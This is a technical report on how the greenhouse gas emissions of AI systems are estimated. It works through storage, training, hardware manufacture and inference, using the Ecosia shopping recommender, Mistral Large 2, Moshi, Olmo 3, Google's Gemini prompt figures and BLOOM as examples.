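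*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) describes DCLM-Pool, a public collection of training text with more than 240 trillion tokens, which is close to a petabyte at about four bytes per token. It also cites 8,930 tonnes of CO2e for the electricity used to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. Storing a petabyte on disk for a year emits 11.2 tonnes, about 0.1% of that. Storage is therefore a small share of emissions for a language model that trains on its text once, but a large share for a service like Meta's, where many models reread tens of petabytes of data that change every day.

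### Storage estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent figures for AI data come mostly from estimates by outside researchers. Wilson and colleagues estimated that storing about 554,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models and data, had used about 1 GWh in total since upload, as of December 2025. That is some 380 tonnes of CO2e on the US grid. Their calculation assumes 60 kWh per terabyte per year. Cloud Carbon Footprint's disk coefficient works out at 5.7 kWh, which would reduce the total to about 0.1 GWh. They also left out the provider's extra copies and the manufacture of hardware, and both omissions lower the estimate.

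Their estimate for the people who download the datasets is over 2 TWh, about two thousand times as much. It assumes that users keep one download in ten, for three months each. The researchers call this a lower bound, which is hard to accept because they did not measure how many copies people keep and used the same high figure per terabyte.

AI services also have to store what they produce. Zheng and colleagues modelled a collection of generated images that starts with one petabyte in 2025 and takes in 20% more new data each year until 2045. Their model uses a 30-terabyte hard disk that draws 9.5 watts, about half the power per terabyte that Cloud Carbon Footprint uses. They estimated emissions of 5,047 tonnes over the period, 35% from making the disks.

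The electricity part of that total contains an error. The researchers assume 450 watts per petabyte, including cooling. Over a year that is 3,942 kWh, which emits 1,183 kg at their grid intensity of 0.30 kg per kWh, but they use 2,628 kg. With the corrected figure, manufacturing accounts for about 55% of the total.

The same researchers propose storing a compressed intermediate version of each image, about a sixth of the size, and repeating only the last step of generation when someone requests the image. They calculate that this would cut emissions by 75%, or about 70% after the correction. Keeping only the prompt and generating the whole image again cost more than 100 times as much money as storage in a replay of 2.07 billion real image requests.

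Estimates of storage's share of a data centre's embodied emissions differ. *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025) cites 21% to 42%. *Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), on automated software testing, cites data from Microsoft's Azure cloud that attribute 61% of embodied emissions and 33% of operational emissions to storage. These figures cover all kinds of customers, so they should not be used for an AI service, but they are a good reason not to leave the storage row blank.

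### Ecosia's six steps

The Green Consumption Assistant, a research project, adds a row of four phones labelled "sustainable" above the ordinary results on Ecosia's shopping page. The pipeline behind these recommendations is small enough to measure on a laptop and one GPU machine. The project's 2024 paper, *Can Sustainable Shopping Recommendations in Online Retail Help Reduce Global Warming?*, estimates the pipeline's electricity use with CodeCarbon and multiplies it by 485 g per kWh, the carbon intensity of German electricity in 2021. The paper's functional unit is four phone recommendations a day for a year, or 1,460 in all.

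| Step | What happens | How often | kWh a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Programs copy phone pages from online shops and extract the product details | Weekly | 1.515 | 57% |
| 3 | A program extracts repairability and other information from outside sites | Once | 0.00001 | Under 0.1% |
| 4 | The researchers fine-tune a language model to match products across sites | Once | 1.029 | 39% |
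| 5 | The model matches the week's phones with the outside information | Weekly | 0.090 | 3% |
| 6 | Software ranks the phones for display | Daily | 0.019 | 1% |
| Total | | | 2.653 | |

The total comes to about 1.29 kg of CO2e. The researchers list the first two steps as happening once, but their calculation multiplies them by 52 weeks. Scraping, or copying pages from websites, was the largest item. Meta gets its data as a by-product of its service, whereas the assistant has to fetch the same pages repeatedly to keep prices and availability current. Each page takes only about 0.04 Wh, but the assistant scrapes 36,400 a year. The researchers calculate that scraping every ten days would cut this energy by almost 30%, but more prices would be outdated.

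Training looks larger than it should because the researchers assigned all of the matching model's training to phones, although the model serves 19 product categories. Dividing the training energy equally among the categories would leave 0.054 kWh for phones and reduce the year's total to 1.68 kWh, with scraping making up 90%. If the model stayed in use for several years, training's annual share would be even smaller.

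The result also depends on the functional unit. Dividing the emissions by 1,460 recommendations gives 0.88 g per recommendation. The row of phones appeared on 28,287 searches in four months, or about 85,000 a year at that rate, so dividing by searches instead gives 0.015 g per search.

The researchers ran the measurements ten times and report a range of 1.282 to 1.289 kg, which shows only that the method gives repeatable results. They measured the scraping on a laptop rather than on the servers that normally do it, using the processor's rated power, and scaled up from a sample of 130 pages. They also had to simulate the sixth step, because Ecosia runs it.

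### What the Ecosia total leaves out

The researchers state that they left out idle time, cooling, hardware manufacture, maintenance and users' devices, each of which would raise the total. They do not mention the electricity needed to keep the product database on a drive all year, although the database keeps every product it has ever recorded. The sizes in the table are illustrative, not measured. The table uses the same German grid figure and, where possible, values from earlier examples.

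| Left out | Illustration | Would add |
|---|---|---|
| Idle time | 1% of a server that draws 100 watts all year | 4.2 kg |
| Cooling and power losses | A PUE of 1.59, the world average cited earlier | 0.8 kg |
| Hardware manufacture | Ten hours on a server at 28 g per hour | 0.3 kg |
| Maintenance | One eight-hour day on a 30-watt laptop | 0.1 kg |
| Users' devices | Five extra seconds per search on a 30-watt laptop | 1.7 kg |
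| Storing the database | 100 gigabytes in three copies on flash | 1.5 kg |

Including any one of idle time, users' devices or storage could more than double the published total. The illustration for users' devices covers only the extra seconds, because the researchers assume that people would search for phones anyway. By the same reasoning, they were right to leave out the rest of Ecosia's shopping page. They also excluded building the database and trying out earlier versions of the matching model, both of which would raise the total further.

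The researchers compare their 1.29 kg with 554 to 1,273 kg of avoided emissions, which are a second-order effect of using the service and belong on a separate line. They counted 694 clicks on the recommended phones in four months, tripled that to cover a full year, and assumed that 1.8% of clicks led to a purchase, the average rate for shopping adverts on Google and Bing. That gives 37 purchases, each saving 15 to 34 kg because the owner would keep the phone longer.

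They had no data on actual purchases. Even three purchases would save at least 45 kg, far more than the software emits under any of the assumptions above, but only if the label changed the buyers' choices. If the people who clicked were already looking for a durable phone, the service avoided no emissions.

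## Mistral Large 2: training and hardware manufacture

For Ecosia's recommendations, the choice of rule for dividing a model's training emissions among its uses can change the footprint by more than a third, even though training took only one kilowatt-hour. For a large language model, the training emissions to be divided amount to thousands of tonnes.

The French company Mistral AI published a life cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2 in July 2025. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried it out with support from ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports total greenhouse gas emissions of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage", and 1.14 g of CO2e for a 400-token answer from the company's chatbot, Le Chat. Both figures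 use location-based electricity emissions.

### The stages in each figure

Mistral published its list of life-cycle stages as an image, and Willison (2025) gives the text in a blog post. The table applies the image's percentages to the 20,400 tonnes and shows which stages the per-answer figure covers.

| Stage | Share | Tonnes | In the 1.14 g? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model conception: downloading and storing training data, developers' laptops | Under 1% | Under 200 | No |
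| Data-centre construction: building and support equipment | Under 1% | Under 200 | Probably a share |
| Making, transporting and scrapping servers | 11% | 2,240 | A share |
| Training and inference: power for servers and support equipment | 85.5% | 17,440 | Inference only |
| Network traffic | Under 1% | Under 200 | Probably |
| Users' equipment: manufacture and power | 3% | 610 | No |
| Effects of using the answers | Not counted | | No |

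Mistral says that the 1.14 g excludes users' devices and that both results include upstream emissions, such as those from making servers. The other entries in the last column follow from Mistral's description of the 1.14 g as the "marginal" impact of inference, meaning the impact of one more answer.

Mistral calls the total the footprint of "training" the model, but it also covers inference, networks and phones. Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, so by January 2025 customers had been using it for only about six months. The 18-month total therefore probably includes development or the use of earlier models.

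### How much of the total is training

Willison found it frustrating that Mistral gave one number for training and inference together. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* wrongly attributed the whole 85.5% to training, and *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials* did the same with all 20,400 tonnes.

Mistral's other results allow a rough estimate. For both the total and the single answer, it reports water use and the depletion of minerals, which it converts into an equivalent weight of antimony, a scarce element. Dividing each total by the amount per answer gives the largest number of answers that the total could contain:

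- Greenhouse gases: 20,400 tonnes ÷ 1.14 g = 17.9 billion answers
- Water: 281,000 cubic metres ÷ 45 ml = 6.2 billion answers
- Minerals: 660 kg ÷ 0.16 mg = 4.1 billion answers

The lowest limit, 4.1 billion answers, applies because 6 billion would have depleted more minerals than the assessment's total. At 1.14 g each, 4.1 billion answers emit about 4,700 tonnes, or 23% of the total. Subtracting these emissions and those of the users' equipment leaves about 15,000 tonnes for training and the hardware it used. This estimate assumes that all the traffic resembled Mistral's sample answer, but training seems to account for most of the total.

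### Dividing training among the answers

The first worked example divided training emissions by the number of requests. A provider can also divide them by the number of tokens:

training share of an answer = training emissions × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens served in the model's life

The next table divides 15,000 tonnes among answers of 400 tokens. The traffic and lifetimes are invented.

| Answers per day | Six months' use | One year | Two years |
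|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 82 g | 41 g | 21 g |
| 10 million | 8.2 g | 4.1 g | 2.1 g |
| 100 million | 0.8 g | 0.4 g | 0.2 g |

The results differ by a factor of 400 for the same training run. At 10 million answers a day, the training share per answer would take more than three and a half years to fall to 1.14 g, and many providers replace their models sooner. If Mistral had stopped using Large 2 in January 2025, the model would have given at most 4.1 billion answers, each with a training share of at least 3.7 g. That is more than three times the emissions of the answer itself.

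Whether emissions are divided by tokens or by requests matters when answers vary in length. In the middle cell of the table, the training share is about 10 mg per token, so a 50-token reply is assigned 0.5 g and a 2,000-token report is assigned 21 g. Dividing by requests would assign both the same amount. Dividing by tokens is better for a chatbot because longer answers use more of the model's capacity.

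Nobody knows how much an open model is used in total, so its training emissions can't be divided accurately across its uses. Anyone can download the French model Lucie 7B, and Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, note that reuse by unknown third parties limits what an assessment can cover. They report emissions of 21 tonnes for the training run, including a share of the hardware's emissions, and leave inference for a later study.

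### Experiments and failed runs

The 21 tonnes for Lucie cover the run that produced the model and the preparation of its data. Developers also use accelerators for trial versions, tests and failed runs. Kyutai, a French research lab, gave outside researchers its logs from the nine-month development of Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses these logs to work out where the accelerator time went.

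| Activity | Share of accelerator time |
|---|---|
| Designing and tuning the model, including abandoned directions | 71% |
| Ablation studies and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Training the final versions | Under 4% |

An ablation study retrains a model with one part changed or removed to see how much that part contributes. Kyutai ran most of its ablation studies after it had finished the model, partly to support the claims in its scientific paper. The studies used about three times as much accelerator time as the final training.

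The whole project used 3.26 million GPU-hours and emitted 319 tonnes: 154 from powering the servers, 60 from cooling and other data-centre overheads, and 105 from making the hardware. If emissions are proportional to GPU-hours, the final training emitted less than 13 tonnes, and a footprint that counted only that would be at least 25 times too low.

Failed runs made up 42% of all the runs in the logs, but most were short, and only four of the 1,472 used more than a GPU-year. The ratio of total to final training was about 6.5 for Moshi's text model, which follows a well-known design, and about 40 for the speech model, for which the lab had few earlier results to copy.

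The emissions in tonnes are less certain than each source's share because Kyutai did not record electricity use. López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed that the GPUs ran at 95% of their rated power, and they calculate that an average of 50% would lower the total by 18%. They left out data collection and storage, hardware disposal, and some extra machines that Kyutai rented for three months.

A team that builds on its own earlier work probably needs fewer experiments for each final run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the emissions of Olmo 3, a family of open text models from the Allen Institute for AI. Final training runs emitted 647 tonnes and development 2,757 tonnes. Generating synthetic training data added 675 tonnes and manufacturing the GPUs added 172 tonnes, for a total of 4,251 tonnes. Development took 82% of the GPU-hours, excluding data generation,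 so reporting only the final runs would understate the computing about fivefold. Three years earlier, the developers of the language model BLOOM found that final training took 31% of the project's computing. The ratio of total computing to final-run computing therefore has to come from the project's own logs.

Mistral's list of stages has no line for experiments, and López-Rauhut and colleagues note that its report does not clearly mention research and development. The size of the total suggests that it includes some of this work. The largest Llama 3.1 model has more than three times as many parameters as Mistral Large 2, but the electricity for its training emitted 8,930 tonnes, well below the 15,000 estimated above for Mistral Large 2. Mistral could also have used dirtier electricity or a longer training run.

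### Charging an answer for the server

As in the first worked example, an answer's share of the hardware emissions is the server's embodied emissions multiplied by the fraction of the server's life used to produce the answer. *Toward a Sustainable Software Architecture Community* (Moghaddam, Alipour and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for the measuring tool EcoLogits. If a server answers several requests at once, they share its time.

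In the Moshi study, for example, each server holds eight H100 GPUs, and the estimates for its parts add up to 5,430 kg of manufacturing emissions. The researchers assume that a server lasts four years and works 60% of the time, or 21,024 hours, which gives 258 g per working hour. If an answer takes ten seconds and the server writes twenty at once, each answer uses half a second of server time, and its share of the manufacturing emissions is 0.036 g.

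The assumed working time has a large effect on each answer's share of the hardware emissions. Dividing by every hour of the four years, as the Green Software Foundation does in its example, gives 0.022 g, but the emissions for the 40% of the time when the server is idle are then not assigned to any answer. At 40% utilisation, the share rises to 0.054 g. Extending the life of the Moshi servers from four years to six would cut the project's hardware emissions by a third and its total by 11%.

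### Counting the whole server

The accelerators use most of a server's electricity, but manufacturing the rest of the equipment also causes emissions. ADEME's *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts eight graphics cards at 60 to 150 kg of CO2e each, from raw materials to disposal but excluding use. The next table compares that range with estimates that count more of the equipment. The figures per GPU are each study's total divided by its number of GPUs.

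| What the estimate counts | System | Embodied emissions per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| The card alone | Eight cards in ADEME's study | 60 to 150 kg |
| The card alone | H100, Lucie study | 164 kg |
| The card alone | H100, Moshi study | 270 kg |
| The whole server | Lucie | 514 kg |
| The whole server | Moshi | 679 kg |
| Servers, network, storage and spare parts | Kuma cluster | 1,210 kg |
| Servers, storage, power supply and cooling | Lucie | 1,490 kg |

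The Kuma figures come from *Green500* (2026), which describes a research cluster entered in a ranking of energy-efficient supercomputers. In the Lucie study, the GPUs account for 239 tonnes, only 11% of the emissions from manufacturing the system. Storage, with 7.6 petabytes of flash and 39 petabytes of hard disks, accounts for 541 tonnes, more than twice as much.

Memory accounts for much of the rest of a server's footprint. Moshi's 32 memory modules together cause 1,860 kg of emissions, close to the 2,160 kg for the eight GPUs, although each module causes only about a fifth as much as a GPU. *EcoServe* likewise finds that the host computer accounts for over half of the embodied emissions of AI servers, mainly because of memory, storage and circuit boards. In the machine modelled in *Cache Your Prompt When It's Green*, flash storage can account for 77% of the embodied emissions, compared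 with 17% for the four GPUs.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Towards Data-center Level Carbon Modeling and Optimization for Deep Learning Inference* that leaving out parts such as the mainboard can make an estimate of manufacturing emissions up to 7.5 times too low. They compared two estimates for the same ordinary Dell server. One gave 23 kg for the processors. The other, made with the method server makers use for their own reports, gave 175 kg for the processors and mainboard.

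Counting more equipment does not always give a higher figure per hour, because the assumed lifetime and idle time also matter. *Green500* reports 23 g of embodied emissions per GPU-hour for Kuma, assuming six years of constant use. The figure for the Moshi servers is 32 g, even though it leaves out the network, because the researchers assume a shorter life and some idle time. On Kuma's assumptions it would be 13 g. Morrison and colleagues also use 13 g for Olmo 3, but they count only the GPU, over four years. That implies about 455 kg per card, three times the top of ADEME's range. The high estimate for the card happens to offset the omission of the server.

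Mistral may have undercounted the equipment around its servers. It puts data-centre construction, including support equipment, at under 1% of emissions, compared with 11% for the servers. On the Lucie system, Léobet and colleagues attribute 41 tonnes a year to the power supply and cooling, excluding the building, and 75 to the servers. The same ratio would give Mistral about 6%. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* uses an estimate of 2,400 tonnes for building and maintaining a one-megawatt data centre over 20 years. A data centre of that size can power about 98 of the Moshi servers, so each server's share would be 1.2 tonnes a year, compared with 1.4 for its own manufacture. *Green500*, however, excludes the building and cooling as minor contributors. Better data are needed to settle the question.

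Hardware manufacture accounts for a third of Moshi's emissions with French electricity, but would account for about 5% with average American electricity. Léobet and colleagues report a 46% share for the system that trained Lucie, also in France. That figure includes 18 tonnes a year from leaking refrigerant and generator fuel, without which the share is 42%.

Mistral says it had to approximate the embodied emissions of its GPUs because no reliable inventory existed, and Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* calls on manufacturers such as Nvidia to publish more. ADEME's card assessments, published ten months later, fill part of this gap. ADEME's detailed analysis of Nvidia's A100, which included a teardown, changed the carbon estimate by less than 2%. The larger uncertainties now seem to lie in the rest of the server, its storage and its working life.

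### Whether an answer should carry a share of training

Mistral's 1.14 g leaves out training, and there is a good argument for that, because training was over before the user typed the question and one more question cannot add to its emissions. López-Rauhut and colleagues distinguish between a consequential assessment, which predicts what a decision would change, and an attributional one, which works out the emissions that belong to a product. Someone deciding whether to send a prompt needs the consequential figure. If a model has a training share of 4.1 g per prompt, as in the middle cell of the earlier table, adding it to the 1.14 g would suggest that skipping 1,000 prompts saves 5.2 kg, when it would save at most 1.14 kg.

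Including training in the figure per answer can also make a wasteful provider look more efficient. If the provider in that example doubled its traffic by adding AI answers that nobody had asked for, the figure would fall from 5.2 g to 3.2 g, while its total emissions would rise by about 4,200 tonnes a year.

However, the argument for leaving training out also applies to hardware, which weakens it. One more question does not cause a factory to build a server, yet Mistral includes server manufacture in its marginal figure. This is defensible if "marginal" refers to the long run, because a hundred times as much traffic would require many more servers, while the same trained model could serve all of it.

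In the long run, though, traffic probably affects training as well, because a popular chatbot gives its owner a reason to train the next model and some of the money to do it. Suppose 10% more traffic led a company to spend 2% more on training. Each extra answer would then cause a fifth of the average training share, or 0.8 g in the example, raising the marginal figure from 1.14 g to about 2 g. Nobody has measured this effect, but it is probably above zero for a commercial chatbot and close to zero for a research model such as Moshi, where most of the computing went into finding out what worked.

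The best reason for including training is that a product's footprint should cover all its emissions. Even 4.1 billion answers at 1.14 g each would account for only 23% of Mistral's total. If every customer used the 1.14 g figure, most of the emissions would appear only in Mistral's own footprint. Anyone setting emission factors for companies that buy AI services must also decide whether to include training.

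Most of these problems can be avoided by reporting 1.14 g for the answer on one line and a training share on another, with the number of answers it assumes. A person deciding whether to send a prompt can use the first line, and a company preparing an inventory can add both. Mistral's own proposal is similar. It suggests that developers could be required to publish the absolute impact of training and the marginal impact of an answer, while the ratio of inference to life-cycle impacts could remain optional. Outsiders need that ratio to estimate how many answers a model has produced, and Mistral did not publish its own. A year later, ADEME's *IA générative, comment quantifier les impacts ?* (2026) still described the industry as opaque and called for support for a common assessment method.

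## Gemini text prompts: inference, idle machines and cooling

Mistral did not disclose how much of the 1.14 g it reports per answer comes from accelerators, idle machines or cooling. Google published such a breakdown for its Gemini assistant a month later, in August 2025. Elsworth and colleagues calculated that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh and emitted 0.03 g of CO2e.

Most earlier estimates came from outside researchers, who ran open models on test machines or calculated energy from chip specifications. Google measured the energy used by the machines that answer real users. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton compares this favourably with publications that rely on theoretical models or small test systems.

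### From power readings to watt-hours per prompt

Google listed every model that serves the Gemini app, including the smaller supporting ones. It then matched each model to its jobs (sets of tagged computations) and to the AI computers assigned to those jobs. For each computer, it measured the power drawn by the host tray and accelerator trays at their power supplies. It also tracked how long the computer was assigned to the job and how much of that time it was idle.

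These readings go into six formulas:

- total = machine power × assigned time × PUE
- overhead = machine power × assigned time × (PUE − 1)
- idle = idle power × idle time
- active = total − overhead − idle
- host = active × host power ÷ machine power
- accelerators = active × accelerator power ÷ machine power

Machine power is the hourly average for the host and accelerators together. Google adds up the first three quantities over every machine and every hour, then divides each kind of energy by the number of prompts. It measures over at least a day, so prompts only partly processed at the start or end make no noticeable difference.

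An invented machine spends one hour assigned to a model. It draws 4 kW on average, 1.2 kW for the host and 2.8 kW for the accelerators. It stands idle for 15 minutes at 1.6 kW, the campus PUE is 1.09, and the machine answers 18,000 prompts. I chose these numbers to give results close to Google's.

| | Invented machine, one hour | Per prompt | Google's median prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 2.52 kWh | 0.140 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
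| Host processors and memory | 1.08 kWh | 0.060 Wh | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.40 kWh | 0.022 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.36 kWh | 0.020 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 4.36 kWh | 0.242 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

The idle row covers only machines assigned to the model. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, points out that it therefore excludes spare capacity that Google holds for its whole fleet. It also excludes the electricity for cooling idle machines, which is counted in the overhead row because the overhead formula uses all the assigned time.

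### Why the narrower figure is 0.10 Wh

Google also calculated a figure of 0.10 Wh by approximating the method of most earlier studies. It counts only the energy used by accelerators in the tenth of data centres that use the least energy per prompt. Vahdat and Dean (2025), two senior Google engineers, call this result "an optimistic scenario at best" in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, their summary of the study.

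The two calculations differ in two ways, and the published breakdown makes it possible to separate them.

| Energy per prompt | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 0.04 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 0.01 Wh |
| All four | 0.24 Wh | 0.17 Wh |

Counting all four sources instead of the accelerators alone multiplies the result by about 1.7 in either column. Moving from the best data centres to the whole fleet multiplies it by about 1.4 with either set of sources. Together, these changes give the factor of 2.4 between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh. How much of the 0.14 Wh difference comes from the extra sources depends on the order of the changes. They account for 0.10 Wh if the move to the whole fleet comes first, and 0.07 Wh if the extra sources are added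 first.

Elsworth and colleagues attribute the effect of sampling to better use of the machines. This probably explains most of the effect, but a data centre could also rank highly because it happened to receive shorter prompts or run smaller models.

The factor of 1.7 is useful to anyone who has only an accelerator reading. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates of inference energy, uses Google's 1.72 to scale up accelerator-only estimates. Only one estimate in the database fully counts idle capacity. Google's 1.72 includes idle machines, which Bahi's common boundary excludes. Without the 0.02 Wh for idle machines, the factor would be about 1.57, but the difference affects only three of his estimates.

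### Emissions by the two electricity methods

Google calculates the emissions of a prompt with the same formula as the first worked example. Hardware accounts for 0.010 g, which covers the accelerators, processors and memory and a little of Google's direct emissions. Elsworth and colleagues used Google's 2024 market-based factor for the electricity, 94 g per kWh. They also give the location-based factor, 345 g per kWh, so anyone can repeat the calculation with it.

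Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* (2026) gives the 2025 Scope 2 emissions of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as 15.1 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based one. New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* reports the electricity use for the same year. Dividing emissions by electricity use gives an emission factor for each method, and the last two rows of the table apply these factors to the same 0.24 Wh.

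| Method and year of factor | Factor | Electricity | With hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-based, 2024 | 94 g/kWh | 0.023 g | 0.033 g |
| Location-based, 2024 | 345 g/kWh | 0.083 g | 0.093 g |
| Market-based, 2025 | about 65 g/kWh | 0.016 g | 0.026 g |
| Location-based, 2025 | about 347 g/kWh | 0.083 g | 0.093 g |

Electricity emissions are 3.7 times as high under the location-based method as under the market-based one, and total emissions are 2.8 times as high. Hardware makes up 30% of the market-based total and 11% of the location-based total. Between 2024 and 2025, the market-based emission factor fell by almost a third, although the grids that supply Google became no cleaner on average.

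The Decoder criticised Google for reporting only market-based emissions because, as Dodge and colleagues also argued, buying certificates does not cut a data centre's own emissions. The researchers Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao made the same objection in Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use*, and added that Google's water figure, about five drops per prompt, omits the water that power plants consume. Google says it follows the market-based standard of the GHG Protocol. That justifies reporting the market-based figure but not leaving out the location-based one. Alphabet publishes both every year for the whole company.

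A single worldwide factor also hides large regional differences. In North America, Alphabet's purchases reduce its Scope 2 emissions by 93%, from 11.7 million tonnes to 0.8 million. In Asia Pacific the reduction is only 16%, from 2.2 million tonnes to 1.9 million. Asia Pacific accounts for 15% of the company's location-based emissions but two thirds of its market-based emissions, so a prompt answered by a data centre in Asia probably has a much larger market-based footprint than 0.023 g.

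The emissions for the narrower calculation are less clear. Bahi noticed that Google's paper gives 0.01 g in the text but 0.02 g in a table, where electricity accounts for 0.016 g. At 94 g per kWh, 0.10 Wh would emit 0.009 g and 0.17 Wh would emit 0.016 g. Google therefore probably calculated the table's emissions from the energy of all four sources in the best data centres, although the energy figure beside them covers only accelerators.

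### What the median leaves out

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the "median prompt" is the average energy per prompt for one model, not the energy of the middle individual prompt. For each day, Google calculates every model's average energy per prompt and ranks the models from lowest to highest. It then adds up the prompts in that order until it reaches half of the total, and uses the average for the model at that point.

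Elsworth and colleagues prefer the median because the distribution of energy per prompt is skewed. A small share of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy because they involve many tokens or go to models with few users. These outliers vary a lot over time, so the average would shift with them, and it would not describe a typical user's prompt.

An invented service with three models shows what this does to a total:

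| Model | Share of prompts | Energy per prompt | Energy per million prompts to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 55% | 0.24 Wh | 132 kWh |
| Standard | 35% | 1 Wh | 350 kWh |
| Reasoning | 10% | 5 Wh | 500 kWh |
| All | 100% | 0.98 Wh on average | 982 kWh |

Multiplying the median, 0.24 Wh, by a million prompts gives 240 kWh, about a quarter of the real total. The median is also sensitive to small shifts in usage. If the fast model's share fell from 55% to 49% because prompts moved to the standard model, the median would jump from 0.24 to 1 Wh, but the average would rise by only about 5%.

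Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled the size of this error for Australian universities. They simulated six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, and found that the most energy-intensive 10% of requests used about 60% of the electricity. Multiplying a typical figure per query by the number of prompts that staff and students type would understate the total by a factor of about 3.4, partly because of this skew and partly because each visible prompt sets off extra calls when the software uses agents or tools.

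Garland and Heneghan's model estimates 17.3 MWh a year for a university with 20,000 students, with a range of 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. On the 400 g grid used in earlier examples, that is 6.9 tonnes of CO2e, compared with 2.0 tonnes using the typical figure. They chose the mix of tasks for illustration rather than measuring it. It is much more certain that the typical figure gives too low a total than how far off it is.

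New Project Media reports that Google's data centres used 11.8 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. That increase would supply about 135 billion extra median text prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each. Such prompts clearly do not drive the growth, which must come from heavier prompts, training, cloud customers and Google's other products.

The median is a reasonable measure of the energy a typical prompt uses, but it is the wrong number for a company's emissions inventory, which needs the average or, better, the total. Google had to know the total energy and the total prompt count to produce its figure, so it could publish the average as well.

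Comparison is also difficult because, as Llopis-Garcia points out, Google gives no token count for the median prompt. By the location-based method, Mistral's 1.14 g is about 12 times Google's 0.093 g, but Mistral's figure is for a 400-token answer, and the median Gemini answer may be shorter or longer.

### The sources outside Google's boundary

Elsworth and colleagues list what they exclude and give a reason in each case:

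| Source | Google's reason for excluding it |
|---|---|
| Networks outside Google | Google does not control them |
| Network inside the data centre, apart from links within an AI computer | Google estimates that it is negligible for a text prompt |
| Users' phones and laptops | Google does not control them |
| Training | The study covers serving only; Google leaves training to future work |
| Data storage | The study covers serving only |

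The study also covers only text prompts. MIT Technology Review's report, *In a first, Google has released data* (2025), notes that other kinds of task can need much more energy.

It is sensible to decide which emissions a company must manage by what it controls, but the emissions outside its control may not be small. In the first worked example, one minute on a 30-watt laptop used 0.5 Wh, twice the energy of Google's median prompt. Google also has some influence over how long people spend on their laptops, because it decides how long Gemini's answers are.

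Researchers disagree about whether the data centre's internal network is negligible. Garland and Heneghan allow an extra 10% for it, following an earlier modelling study that relied on the power specifications of an Nvidia reference system. That would add about 0.02 Wh to the prompt, as much as the idle machines do. Google is better placed to know because it can meter its own switches, but it gives no number to support its estimate. Elsworth and colleagues also do not mention the ordinary servers around the AI computers, such as those that receive the prompt or run a web search for the model.

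The arguments for and against leaving out training are the same as for Mistral's answer. But Google has not published training emissions for the Gemini models behind the figure, so readers cannot estimate the missing share as they can for Mistral.

### A figure from May 2025

The median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is for May 2025 only. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median prompt used 33 times as much energy a year earlier, or about 8 Wh. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. They present 0.24 Wh as far below earlier estimates, such as 3 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt in 2023, but Google's own median in May 2024 was well above 3 Wh.

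Emissions per prompt also fell by a reported factor of 44. Part of this came from Google's power contracts, which cut the market-based emission factor from 135 to 94 g per kWh. The location-based factor fell only from 366 to 345 g per kWh, so by that method emissions per prompt fell by a factor of about 35. Most of the reduction therefore doesn't depend on the accounting method.

Google does not seem to have published a newer figure per prompt. Google's *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, a web page that links to its 2026 environmental report, still gives the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, was still discussing the same study in November 2026. Google has changed its models several times since May 2025, and a figure that fell by a factor of 33 in one year may be badly out of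 date after eighteen months. The current figure could be higher or lower, because newer models may be more efficient but may also write more hidden reasoning before they answer.

Vahdat and Dean state in a footnote that nobody outside Google has checked the per-prompt figure. Ernst & Young reviewed Alphabet's annual emissions, but only to the lower of the two usual standards of assurance. The best outside comparison is with other estimates, such as Bahi's reference value of 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh. Google's figure is therefore plausible but towards the low end.

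### BLOOM: a large model with few users

Google's figure for idle machines is small because the Gemini app has enough traffic to keep its machines busy. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) describes a 2022 test with less traffic, in which BLOOM, an open language model, ran on a rented cloud machine with 16 GPUs and answered users' requests for about 18 days. The machine answered 230,768 requests, or 558 an hour, one at a time instead of in batches.

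CodeCarbon recorded 914 kWh over the period, which is about 4 Wh per request. The GPUs took 75% of it, memory 23% and processors 2%. This leaves out cooling and power losses. On the local grid, at 394 g per kWh, each request emitted about 1.6 g. (The published total of 340 kg implies 1.5 g, but 914 kWh at that intensity gives 360 kg.)

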